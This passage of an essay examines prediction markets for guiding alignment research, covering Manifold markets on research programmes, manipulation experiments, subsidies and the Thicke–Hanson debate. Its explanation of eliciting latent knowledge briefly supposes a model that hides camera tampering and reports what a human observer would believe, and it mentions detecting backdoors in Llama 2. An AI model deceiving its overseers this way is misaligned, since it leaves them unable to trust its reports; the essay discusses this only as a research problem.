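Another reader worried that the markets might harm LessWrong. If people choose projects by whether their posts will pass a karma threshold, researchers have a reason to exploit weaknesses in the site's voting and moderation. The reader did not think this experiment would do any damage, but expected lower-quality posts and more work for moderators if the practice spread.

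JasonB replied that the experiment used karma as a measure of success, not a target, because mentors and students would gain no more from a popular post than any other author would. There were only nine ideas to choose from, and using several outcomes limited the advantage of an idea that merely suited the forum. Traders who had bet on a high score might want to push it up, but those who had bet on a low one would want to push it down. Both sites forbid such manipulation, and Geodesic would cancel a market that someone had seriously distorted. JasonB agreed that wider use of research futarchy would require better measures.

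This answer seems sufficient for nine student projects. It would be much weaker for a funder awarding grants, because researchers would then be competing for money based on their expected karma. The claim that opposing traders cancel out is also doubtful, since a project's authors and their friends have other reasons to want a high score. If the threshold counts karma, as the exchange assumes, nine strong votes from users with 1,000 karma each would push a post past 50.

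## Public markets on alignment research programmes

### Questions a researcher could use

Geodesic's markets helped it choose among small student projects. Someone planning years of work would want forecasts about whole research programmes. In 2022 John Wentworth, one of the strict judges named in the proposal for audited alignment grants, complained that almost nobody was trying to provide them. He had looked through the AI questions on Manifold and found many variations on how soon AI systems would reach some level of ability. Other forecasting sites were much the same. Wentworth thought alignment mainly lacked relevant questions, and that the accuracy of the answers might become a problem later.

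He listed some questions that affected his daily work. Which recent papers on interpretability (the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour) will seem correct and valuable in a year or two? Will infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory for agents whose hypotheses describe only part of the world, ever help with real systems? If he stops working on a certain conjecture, will someone else prove it? He saw two questions underlying all of these: what he would later wish he had paid attention to, and what he would wish he had dropped sooner.

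Wentworth considered a forecast useful if it would make a researcher change her plans, read about an approach that others were optimistic about, or look for a problem she had missed. Most forecasts of AI capabilities did none of this for him. A market on a big advance in interpretability was a partial exception, because if other people were about to solve that problem, he could work on something complementary. A Manifold employee suggested that markets could at least convince people that AI was advancing quickly. Wentworth replied that most people don't trust prediction markets or pay attention to them.

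Questions about timing, such as whether a model will reach a certain benchmark score by a certain date, are popular because they are easy to understand and settle. Good questions about research often need an expert to write them. The Manifold employee conceded that by making markets easy to open, the site had encouraged questions with wide appeal. One of Wentworth's readers thought that casual bettors wanted questions they could understand, serious forecasters wanted precise wording, and researchers wanted questions about their daily work.

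In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere describes a similar problem on Metaculus, another forecasting site. Its tournament on AI progress began with questions about the number of language-processing preprints, the software industry's share of US GDP and the price of computing power. Sempere suggests asking whether particular safety agendas will succeed, or how the funder Open Philanthropy will later rate its own safety grants. But he warns that these might be worse forecasting questions, because defining their terms precisely takes a lot of work. A colleague of his knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI".

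Wentworth proposed betting on a person's future opinion to avoid the problem of definitions. A fairly new researcher would write down questions such as "how will I rank the importance of this approach in three years?", promise to answer them when the time came, and open a market on each.

### Four programmes and one judge

The LessWrong user tailcalled volunteered and opened four Manifold markets in October 2022. They covered natural abstractions, infra-Bayesianism, shard theory (which holds that a learning system's values form from many influences, each active in particular situations) and the safety of brain-like AGI (AI that learns roughly as a human brain does). Natural abstractions is Wentworth's own programme. It rests on the idea that simple concepts describe the world well and that any learning system will converge on them. If so, researchers may be able to find those concepts inside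 a neural network.

tailcalled, in *Will tailcalled think that the Natural Abstractions alignment research program has achieved…*, promised to decide on 20 October 2026 whether the programme had produced anything important in the previous four years. Unless the answer was obvious, tailcalled would probably consult respected alignment researchers, "such as John Wentworth or Steven Byrnes". Since Byrnes is the main researcher behind brain-like AGI, each of the two advisers has an interest in one of the four verdicts.

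Traders also knew the judge's opinion at the start, when tailcalled wrote that the natural abstractions programme seemed to have stalled, with no real news for perhaps half a year. In September 2024 the price was 27%.

That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as important. One reader asked how many important results tailcalled expected from the whole field, since every price depended on that. tailcalled added up gut feelings about each line of work in the four programmes and got 2.2 findings in four years, to be taken "with a huge grain of salt", or an average of 0.55 per programme. If findings arrive at random and at a steady rate, a programme's chance of at least one in four years is 1 − e^(−0.55), or 42%. If none had arrived by September 2024, the chance of one in the remaining 25 months would be about 25%, close to the market's 27%. So the price may have reflected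 little more than the judge's rough guess and the passage of time.

A trader asked what would happen if the work led Wentworth to switch to a different approach. tailcalled replied that finding a good new direction would count as an achievement, but perhaps not if it seemed unrelated to the programme. tailcalled would probably ask Wentworth whether the programme had prompted the change, so the market's resolution could depend on Wentworth's account of his own work.

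Another trader was willing to bet 15,000 mana, Manifold's play money, against the programme at 38%, or 50,000 mana at 50%, but first wanted to talk to tailcalled about their "current feelings" on the question. This was sensible because the contract pays out based on tailcalled's opinion.

Wentworth had also suggested narrower questions, such as how tractable each programme would seem, how useful later researchers would find it, and how far its ideas would spread. Their answers would have been more useful to a researcher than a single verdict on importance. But tailcalled could open only five markets for free, and used four of them on the general question.

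### Eliciting latent knowledge

Jacob Pfau copied tailcalled's format for research on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report information it has when people can't check it. In the standard example, a model predicts what a security camera will show. Someone tampers with the camera so that the picture looks normal, but the model's internal workings contain the information that something is wrong. Researchers want to train the model to report the tampering, but it may instead learn to report what a person watching the screen would believe.

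Manifold's *Will Jacob Pfau think that the Eliciting Latent Knowledge research program…* has the same deadline as tailcalled's markets and the same undefined standard, "something important". In September 2024, after 12 people had traded 277 mana, the price was 66%. By October 2025 it was 31%, after 14 people had traded 2,357 mana, according to a later copy on Manifold. The fall is not necessarily bad news about the research. If important results arrive at a steady rate and none had appeared, the passage of 13 months alone would have lowered a price of 66% to about 40%. A single trader with more mana than the others could account for the rest.

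Another market on the same subject, Manifold's *Will ELK still be a major problem by Oct 20, 2026*, stood at 74% in December 2025. Its creator wrote more detailed rules than tailcalled or Pfau. The market resolves NO if someone finds a solution that is fairly easy to use, if researchers show conclusively that the problem is easy in practice or doesn't need solving, or if they identify a much simpler problem as the one that matters and switch to it. It resolves YES if a solution exists in theory but takes too many resources to use, or if a solution works on some current models but there is no strong reason to expect it to work on much more powerful ones.

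A trader noticed that the rules didn't cover the case where nobody has solved the problem but the creator no longer thinks alignment depends on it. The creator would resolve that as NO, but only with substantial evidence. If the evidence was weak, the creator would "defer extra-hard" to people who still thought the problem was crucial, who probably include many who have spent years working on it. Deference would therefore tend to push an uncertain verdict towards YES.

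The two markets are more useful together than separately. A research programme can produce something important without solving its main problem, so 31% and 74% are compatible, and a newcomer who saw only one market could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Sempere recommends something similar for vague concepts, citing a report by the think tank CSET that combines several overlapping questions into an index. He adds that this costs more and that forecasters can find answering several nearly identical questions dull.

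The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Paul Christiano, aims to formalise heuristic arguments, which give good reasons for a conclusion without proving it. Such arguments might explain why a model predicts that a camera will show a smiling face, and so distinguish a real smile from a tampered picture. The Manifold market *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?* stood at 26% in September 2025.

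An outsider could check some of the market's conditions. For example, it resolves NO if the research yields only a technique that works on toy problems but can't detect backdoors (hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour) in the language model Llama 2. But Christiano, who founded the organisation, could settle the market as YES by publicly stating that the research had substantially advanced alignment.

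### Two bets on Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, with the goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. The team attracted far more betting than any of the smaller programmes.

The Manifold market *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* had a deadline of 1 January 2027. Its creator promised not to bet and was looking for something about as important to alignment as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was to deep learning. Examples included finding the part of GPT-3 that does addition, showing how it develops during training, and editing it to produce chosen errors.

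Traders on Manifold disagreed about whether the examples met the standard. One would have bet YES based on the title alone but thought nothing since the Transformer had been as important, except perhaps the increase in model size. Another thought finding the addition circuit would be a significant advance in interpretability but doubted most alignment researchers would call it a breakthrough. The same result could therefore have counted as a YES under the examples but a NO under the comparison with the Transformer.

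The creator never had to decide, because the rules also required a NO resolution if the team dissolved or reorganised significantly before announcing a breakthrough. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and the market resolved NO on 17 May, more than two and a half years early.

This clause made the price much less useful as an evaluation of the research. Suppose a trader gives the team a 50% chance of surviving until the deadline and, if it survives, a 40% chance of a breakthrough. The contract is worth 20 cents on the dollar to her, and the same to someone who is certain the team will survive but gives it only a 20% chance of a breakthrough. A funder deciding whether to support the same ideas elsewhere would need to know which belief the price reflected.

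In Manifold's *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?*, traders bet on one prominent critic's opinion. The market's creator would judge from Yudkowsky's public statements whether he thought OpenAI's team had solved the core problems as he understood them. One trader asked whether the market should resolve NO immediately, since OpenAI was working on the problems as OpenAI understood them. Another thought it should have the lowest price of any market whose outcome was still uncertain. The creator said the market would be cancelled if Yudkowsky died.

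After the team broke up, the market's creator took a retweet by Yudkowsky as sufficient evidence, resolved the market NO and invited him to object. The most successful trader made only 501 mana, which suggests that the price was close to zero most of the time. Yudkowsky's pessimism was well known, so traders could forecast his verdict while knowing little about the team's work.

### Posts in the LessWrong review

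In LessWrong's annual review, users vote again on the previous year's posts. An automated account opens Manifold markets on whether popular posts will finish in the review's top fifty. The hope is that the review measures lasting value better than early karma does, and that accurate forecasts of the review would give authors credit for lasting work sooner.

These markets are better suited to measuring accuracy than the markets on research programmes, because they cover many posts and a new set settles every year. Suppose one post in ten reaches the top fifty. A forecaster who says 10% for every post will have a Brier score of 0.09, far better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Her probabilities will also be perfectly calibrated, meaning that events she gives a 10% chance happen 10% of the time, but her forecasts don't help anyone choose which posts to read. A market score of 0.08 would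 be only slightly better than hers, even though it would look excellent on its own. As with the replication markets, a fair test would also compare the market with a simple rule, in this case one based on each post's early karma.

Manifold reports that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability, but that average includes markets on politics and sport, so it doesn't show how accurate the markets on the LessWrong review are. Even perfect accuracy on those markets would show only that traders can predict how LessWrong's users will vote.

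### One opinion behind each outcome

The markets on alignment research programmes vary a great deal in size.

| What traders bet on | Whose opinion decides | Traders | Mana traded | Price or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural abstractions achieves something important | tailcalled | 29 | 6,192 | 27% (September 2024) |
| ELK research achieves something important | Jacob Pfau | 14 | 2,357 | 31% (October 2025) |
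| ELK is still a major problem | The market's creator | 30 | 1,117 | 74% (December 2025) |
| Heuristic arguments substantially advance alignment | The market's creator | 5 | 51 | 26% (September 2025) |
| Superalignment produces a breakthrough | The market's creator | 163 | about 38,000 | NO (May 2024) |
| Superalignment succeeds | Yudkowsky | 108 | about 54,000 | NO (May 2024) |

The market on heuristic arguments had attracted about a twentieth of the 1,000 mana that each new user receives on joining. Large totals can also be misleading. Nearly a fifth of the mana in the Yudkowsky market came from one trader, who bought 10,000 mana's worth of NO and asked whether the market could be resolved immediately. Mana can't be exchanged for cash, and the most successful of the 163 traders in the larger market made 1,935 mana, so traders have little incentive to spend a week studying a research programme.

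The two settled markets provide almost no evidence about accuracy, since both resolved NO because of the same event. The open markets will add little. If the 27%, 31% and 26% prices are correct and the outcomes are independent, there is a 37% chance that all three resolve NO. If traders are far too optimistic and each market has only a 10% chance of resolving YES, the chance of three NOs is 73%. Three NOs would therefore be weak evidence that the prices had been too high. Estimating how often events priced at 30% happen, with a standard error of five percentage points, would require about 84 independent markets.

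More outcomes of this kind would still depend on judges' opinions. When the question is broader, the outcome can also depend heavily on how one person frames it. In Manifold's market *In 2025, will I believe that aligning automated AI research AI should…*, 22 people bet on whether its creator would think that most of the field's effort, or at least the largest share, should go to aligning AI systems that do AI research. The creator thought the problem was very important, but resolved the market NO because work on it could not usefully employ as many researchers as interpretability. A trader who had correctly forecast the creator's view of its importance could easily have lost. The creator, who had earlier sold a small bet on YES and promised to stop trading, called it a "very hard question to resolve" and found NO only "marginally better".

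Settling the bets therefore still involves deferring to prominent researchers. tailcalled and the creator of the ELK market both planned to consult respected researchers, Christiano's word could settle the market on his own organisation's work, and a retweet from Yudkowsky was enough to close another. This is less of a problem for Wentworth's original purpose, because a researcher who bets on her own future priorities wants to know what she will think and may reasonably trust the people she would consult. It is more of a problem for a funder who reads the same price as a measure of the programme's merit, because the funder didn't choose who would judge it.

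Relying on one judge is also risky over four years. Sempere observes that forecasting projects often end when the person behind them moves on. Naming several judges in advance, none of them from the programme being evaluated, would reduce both problems, although they would still need an agreed definition of "important".

### A reason to look again

The best defence of these markets is that a researcher can learn something even from an inaccurate price. Suppose she thinks a programme has a 5% chance of achieving anything important. Reading its main papers would take two days, and would save her 20 days of work in the wrong direction if the programme did turn out to be important. She should read them if the chance is above 10%, so on her own estimate she wouldn't. Then she sees a market price of 27%. Even if that is 15 percentage points too high, the chance is 12%, which is enough to make the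 papers worth reading.

A market can also attract people who know something the researchers don't. On the natural abstractions market, one commenter thought Wentworth's latest posts resembled renormalisation group methods, which physicists use to describe how a system behaves at different scales, and suspected that he didn't know the earlier work. tailcalled replied that those methods require knowing the underlying mechanism, which researchers usually won't know for natural abstractions. The commenter then suggested a way to learn the mechanism from data. Anyone considering the programme could learn more from this exchange than from the price. An ordinary comment thread could have produced it, but the market gave strangers a reason to take part.

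Opening a market has some value even if nobody trades, because it records the creator's judgement. In 2022, tailcalled had to say what seemed promising and what seemed stuck, and to promise a second look in 2026. Few researchers leave such a record. A dated list of predictions would serve the same purpose just as well, but it would not show how far other people disagreed.

Geodesic, which had promised to follow market prices, is still the clearest case of prices deciding what alignment researchers work on. The programme markets involved no such promise. In the comments on the natural abstractions and Superalignment markets, traders argued about definitions and offered one another bets, but none reported changing what they worked on because of a price. Wentworth did once change his plans because of the kind of fact a market could forecast, though he worked it out without one. Around 2021 he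 realised how much money was available for alignment research and decided to spend more time training people.

A researcher could test in an afternoon whether a price of 27% makes any difference to how she plans to divide her time among several programmes. She could write down her plan, look at the prices, and note any changes and her reasons for them. The test wouldn't show whether the changes were wise.

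## Thin trading, manipulation and effects on researchers

### What a subsidy buys

Four of the six markets on alignment programmes had 30 traders or fewer. A funder can attract more trading by subsidising the automated trader, and knows its maximum loss in advance. With b = $100 and an opening price of 50 cents, the funder can lose at most $69.31 on a yes-or-no market, or about $34,700 on 500 of them. It would lose that much only if every price had moved fully to the right answer by the close. If prices are accurate and usually close near 20 or 80 cents, the expected loss is about $19.30 per market, or roughly $9,600 in total.

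A panel takes far more of people's time. *A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) estimates that reviewers worldwide spent over 100 million hours on peer review in 2020. For the US, it values a reviewer's hour at $69.25 and 3.6 million reviews at $1.51 billion, which works out at six hours and about $415 per review. Three reviews of each of 500 papers would therefore take 9,000 hours, worth about $623,000.

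This is 18 times the largest possible subsidy, but the comparison leaves out the traders' time. The mock REF markets took about 50 minutes of staff time per paper. For 500 papers, that would be about 420 hours, worth $29,000 at the US reviewer's rate. The market still looks much cheaper than the panel, although 50 minutes of trading is a very different service from 18 hours of reviewing.

Settling the contracts also costs money. If an expert spends six hours deciding each one, the 500 decisions cost about $208,000, six times the subsidy. Auditing a random tenth would cut that to $21,000, and running new experiments would cost much more than either. Overcoming Bias describes a proposal by the blogger Scott Alexander to tax winning payouts at roughly 10% and use the money to test the theories people bet on. With b = $100, a trader who raises a price from 50 to 80 cents and wins collects $138.60,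 so the tax would be about $14, and only much larger markets could fund an experiment this way.

The bigger problem with a small subsidy is that it attracts little attention. Together, the traders in one of these markets can win at most about one hour of a US reviewer's pay from the sponsor, or less than $3.50 each if there are 20 of them. That may be enough for people to report what they already know, but nobody would spend a week on a paper for it. Raising b to $2,000 would increase the cap to $1,386 per market and $693,000 for all 500, slightly more than the panel's time is worth.

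Unpaid reviewers on a panel also have no financial reason to spend a week on a paper, though the problem is less visible there than in a market. An editor who knows them may still think less of them for a careless report.

### Waiting for the payout

A trader who buys a contract can't use the money elsewhere until the contract pays out or she sells it. Suppose a contract has a 50% chance of paying $1 in four years, and other investments earn 5% a year. The average payout of 50 cents is worth only 0.50/1.05⁴, or about 41 cents, today, so she should buy "yes" only below 41 cents. For the same reason, she should buy "no" only below 41 cents, which is when "yes" costs more than 59 cents. If "yes" costs between 41 and 59 cents, a trader who corrects the price expects to earn less than she would from other investments.

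In general, if the true chance is p, the interest rate is r and the payout is T years away, nobody who plans to hold the contract to the end has a reason to correct a price between

p/(1 + r)^T and 1 − (1 − p)/(1 + r)^T.

| Years to payout | True chance 50% | True chance 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.10 to 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.09 to 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.41 to 0.59 | 0.08 to 0.26 |
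| 10 | 0.31 to 0.69 | 0.06 to 0.45 |

Prices are most distorted for long shots. A research programme with a 10% chance of success in ten years could trade at 44 cents without giving anyone a reason to sell. Michael Thicke, then at Bard College, similarly argues in *Prediction Markets for Science: Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?* (2017) that long-term markets are biased towards 50%. He adds that they attract few traders, so their prices may respond poorly to news. He thinks Wegener would have gained little from a market that a body of geologists was to judge a century later.

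Hanson replied in *Compare Institutions To Institutions, Not To Perfection* that a known distortion does no harm, since a reader can work backwards from the price to the accurate forecast. This requires interest to move every price by a known amount, but a price can settle anywhere in the range, so the reader can't recover a single figure. For example, a price of 50 cents on a four-year contract is compatible with any true chance between 39% and 61%.

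Investing the stakes works better. Suppose the organiser puts the dollar behind each pair of "yes" and "no" contracts into bonds that pay 5% a year. After four years the dollar has grown to $1.22, and the winner gets all of it. A "yes" contract with a 50% chance then pays 61 cents on average after four years, which is worth 50 cents today. The range shrinks to a single price, and anyone who sees a different price can expect to profit by correcting it.

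This remedy works fully only if the investment returns as much as traders could earn elsewhere. If a four-year contract pays 5% a year and a trader could earn 8% elsewhere, she would still ignore pricing errors within a range almost 11 points wide. She may also want the money for other bets.

A panel can give a funder its verdict within months. But most panels offer no reward for being right about something that becomes clear four years later, whereas a market does, although the delay makes the reward worth less.

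### Pushing the price

If a grant depends on a market price, the applicant has a reason to manipulate that price. *Information aggregation and manipulation in an experimental market*, published in 2006 by Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter, tested manipulation in a laboratory. Groups of about a dozen people traded an asset worth 0, 40 or 100. Each trader received a clue that ruled out one of the wrong values, so together they had enough information to work out the right one. In some sessions, half of the traders also earned a bonus for a higher price. They bid more, but market prices were no less accurate, because the other traders changed the prices at which they were willing to trade.

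Anyone who trades to move a price, and not to profit, loses money on average to better-informed traders. In the model in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009), these losses give other traders more reason to become informed, so an unpredictable manipulator can make prices more accurate on average.

The effects of manipulation have lasted much longer on a public site. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to three groups. In the first group they bet on "yes" until the price rose by 5 percentage points, in the second they bet on "no" until it fell by 5, and in the third they did not bet. The bets were unrelated to the merits of the question, so traders who knew the right price should have reversed their effects. This table shows the difference between the average prices in the "yes"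 and "no" groups.

| Time since the bet | Difference in price | Share of the push reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

In markets still open after 60 days, traders had reversed only 41% of the push. The bets were also cheap, because the experiment excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 mana ($2 at the time) to move by 5 points.

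Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment on 110 markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, moving each price by 4 points at an average cost of $15.72. The gap between the groups again shrank but did not close in the six days with complete data. Real money therefore doesn't seem to remove the problem, though the sample was too small to show whether it reduces it.

Their model explains why a push can last. In the simulation, eleven traders with equal wealth have beliefs spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and an outsider pushes the price from 50 to 55 cents. The traders reverse only about 40% of the push because they dislike risk and have limited money. They reverse less if they also treat the price as evidence and adjust their beliefs towards it, and none if they accept the price completely.

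Markets on research with 20 traders are more like Manifold than like the laboratory. Traders in the laboratory were all present, knew the possible values and together had enough information to settle the question. Nobody has that information about a research programme, and most traders in a market on one look at the price only occasionally. The number of traders doesn't explain the difference, since the laboratory groups were even smaller. Rasooly and Rozzi mention an earlier experiment in which the effects of horse-race bets disappeared within about 20 minutes. They suggest that people who bet on horses probably agree more closely on the right price.

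Twenty traders is also well within the range of the Manifold experiment, where markets had at least 10 traders and 27 on average. Within a week, traders reversed 17% of a forced price change in markets with fewer traders than the median, and 33% in the rest. A forced rise of 5 points would leave between 3.3 and 4.2 points after a week, which could easily change the order of two papers in a ranking. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, which averaged 56, traders reversed only 37% of the change.

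The subsidised market described earlier would be no harder to move. With b = $100, an author can raise the price from 50 to 60 cents for $22.31. If 50 cents was right, she loses $2.04 on average. Someone who notices and pushes the price back can expect to gain the same $2.04, which is little reward for the time it takes to read even the abstract. Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on the manipulator losing enough money to attract informed traders, and she loses too little in a market this small.

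A funder could publish an independent poll next to each price. In the Manifold experiment, traders reversed 47% of the push within a week when the same question also appeared on Metaculus, and 23% when it did not. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.096) or to other differences between the questions, but a poll is cheap and would be useful anyway. Averaging the price over the last few weeks would also help against a sudden push, though less against one that lasts 60 days.

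Attempts to manipulate a market can do damage even when they fail. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), participants acted as managers who could base decisions on a market's prices. When the market contained manipulators, the managers underused the information in the prices. Suspecting manipulation led them to worse decisions even when there was none.

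Reputation-weighted panels are easy to manipulate too. In the earlier panel of three, reviewer A's opinion had a long-run weight of 0.75. If A overstated her opening estimate by 10 points, the group's final estimate would be 7.5 points higher, and she would pay nothing. An outsider with $22 can't do this, because the manipulator has to be on the panel or know someone who is. A market's price history also shows when someone moved the price, whereas people may never find out that a reviewer exaggerated.

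### Authors who bet on their own work

Researchers know things about their own papers that nobody else does, such as how many versions of an experiment they tried before one worked. If they trade, their knowledge affects the price before any replication begins. Hanson's neutrino laboratory, which trades on its measurement before announcing it, depends on insiders being allowed to trade. But the organisers of the first replication markets barred people working on the replications from betting on their own studies.

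The stronger argument for a ban is that authors can change the outcome. Suppose the inventor of the monitoring tool thinks an independent team has a 60% chance of replicating her result if she shares her code, and a 10% chance if she refuses. The price is 60 cents. She could refuse, then bet on failure until the price falls to 10 cents. With b = $100, her expected profit is about $55, far less than a successful replication is probably worth to her career. With b = $10,000, it is about $5,500, which is enough to tempt her. A subsidy large enough to pay traders for serious research would therefore also reward authors for sabotaging replications.

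Traders' control over the outcome can also be useful. An author who has bet that her study will replicate gains by documenting her method and answering the replicators' questions, which is good for science. The benefit is smaller when the contract pays on something she can produce without better research. Geodesic's mentors, for example, could trade on whether their own students would publish a post or upload a paper, and they could influence both.

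A compromise is to let authors bet only on their own success and to make their trades public. They could not then profit from sabotage. An author with doubts could not lower the price directly, but other traders would notice that she had chosen not to bet on her own paper. The rule would be hard to enforce if she could ask a friend to trade for her.

Peer review has a similar conflict of interest. The person best qualified to judge a new method may be working on a rival one, so she gains if the paper is delayed or never published. She also sees the unpublished result before her competitors do. Editors ask reviewers to declare such interests and exclude those with serious conflicts, so they lose some of the best-informed opinions, as a market does when it bans insiders. In a field as small as alignment research, a strict rule could leave few qualified reviewers or traders. The conflict is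 easier to measure in a market, because an organiser who knows who the traders are can see how much each stands to gain, while an editor has to guess how much a rival would gain from a delay.

### Thicke's case against science markets

Thicke accepts that bias in peer review and consensus without good evidence are problems that current reforms fail to solve. His remaining objections to prediction markets are that they would give misleading answers and change what scientists do.

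The wording of a contract can mislead outsiders. A contract on global warming, for example, has to specify a measurement such as average surface air temperature, which can diverge from the warming people care about. To interpret the price correctly, a reader has to understand the difference, which takes expertise the market was supposed to spare her. Hanson answers that abstracts and press reports mislead outsiders too. He adds that a market on combinations of questions would let some traders specialise in how a measurement relates to a theory. Such a market would still need people who understand that relation and enough trading for their bets to matter.

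Thicke also objects that markets suit short-term, quantitative research, which industry already encourages. If markets offered large profits, scientists might choose projects they could bet on and hold back data until they had traded. Even without large profits, a good betting record could give scientists credibility, so they might spend more time predicting and less time answering important questions.

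Hanson objects that Thicke judges markets against perfection. He writes that every institution works better on short-term questions, and that any reward gives people a reason to withhold information until it benefits them most. His reply is fair on secrecy, since scientists already keep results quiet until they publish, but less persuasive on the choice of topics. Thicke later asked why a science that already overemphasizes the short term should add another incentive to do so.

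In the same reply, Thicke said that he objects to large-scale adoption of prediction markets by bodies such as the US National Science Foundation, perhaps in place of grants, but not to markets on replications. He thinks science works fairly well, so anyone who wants to change it this much should first show strong evidence of the benefits. He compared the likely effects with those of university patents, which he thinks changed research far more than their modest profits would suggest.

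In *Who's afraid of prediction markets?* (2018), the statistician Andrew Gelman noted that Thicke compares markets with the existing system, but found no evidence in the paper that markets would be worse. He considered the objections real but "more theoretical than actual". One of his readers added that a contract needs a planned analysis and a number to determine the payout, so markets could encourage yes-or-no thinking about hypotheses and leave little room for exploratory work.

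In a 2017 reply to Thicke in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, Saana Jukola and Henrik Roeland Visser of Bielefeld University object that prices come without reasons. They argue that if prices replaced reviews, authors would lose useful criticism and the people affected by a decision would get no reasons for it. Hanson had suggested using the trading record to identify who had the best information and then building an explanation from that. Jukola and Visser doubt this would work, because the same trades fit several explanations, and an explanation written afterwards may merely sound plausible.

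Hanson replied that nobody proposes to stop scientists from criticising one another. They criticised each other long before peer review became common in the twentieth century, and he expects them to continue even if markets decide all funding. He added that every institution risks producing explanations invented after the fact. He is probably right that criticism would survive, but authors might get less of it, because a reviewer has to write a report while a trader can sell and say nothing. Until a trader has taken her full position, publishing her reasons would move the price and reduce her profit. Afterwards she can profit by persuading others, but this gives her a motive to publish only the reasons that favour her side.

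No published study seems to have measured whether markets change what researchers work on. The money in markets as small as those on replications is unlikely to have this effect, but reputation more plausibly could. If alignment funders began hiring people with good betting records, researchers would have a reason to prefer questions that a benchmark can settle within a year. Reputation-weighted evaluation distorts research too, as British universities' preparations for the REF showed. In both systems, the damage depends mostly on how much money and prestige a good score brings. A funder can limit it by using market prices as one source of advice and continuing to pay people to write reviews.

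### Legal position

Real-money markets on research are legal in the United States and the United Kingdom in late 2026 if the operator has the right permission. In the US, a public exchange must register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates contracts on future events. Federal law lets the commission block contracts on war, terrorism, assassination, gaming and illegal activity. The list does not mention scientific results. State regulators have challenged registered exchanges in court, mainly over sports. The commission's staff has also let a few universities run small real-money markets without full registration since the 1990s. In Great Britain, the operator normally needs a betting licence from the Gambling Commission. A researcher who trades on her laboratory's confidential data in breach of a duty to her employer risks breaking US law. In Britain, a researcher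 who interferes with the outcome of a bet could be guilty of cheating. The replication markets largely avoided these problems because the organisers supplied the money for trading. A panel of reviewers needs no licence. But the law can't be the only obstacle to markets on research, since British bookmakers have long been free to take bets on science and have offered few. Hanson wrote his plans for academia, on Overcoming Bias, for a world in which enough people care about accurate academic beliefs.
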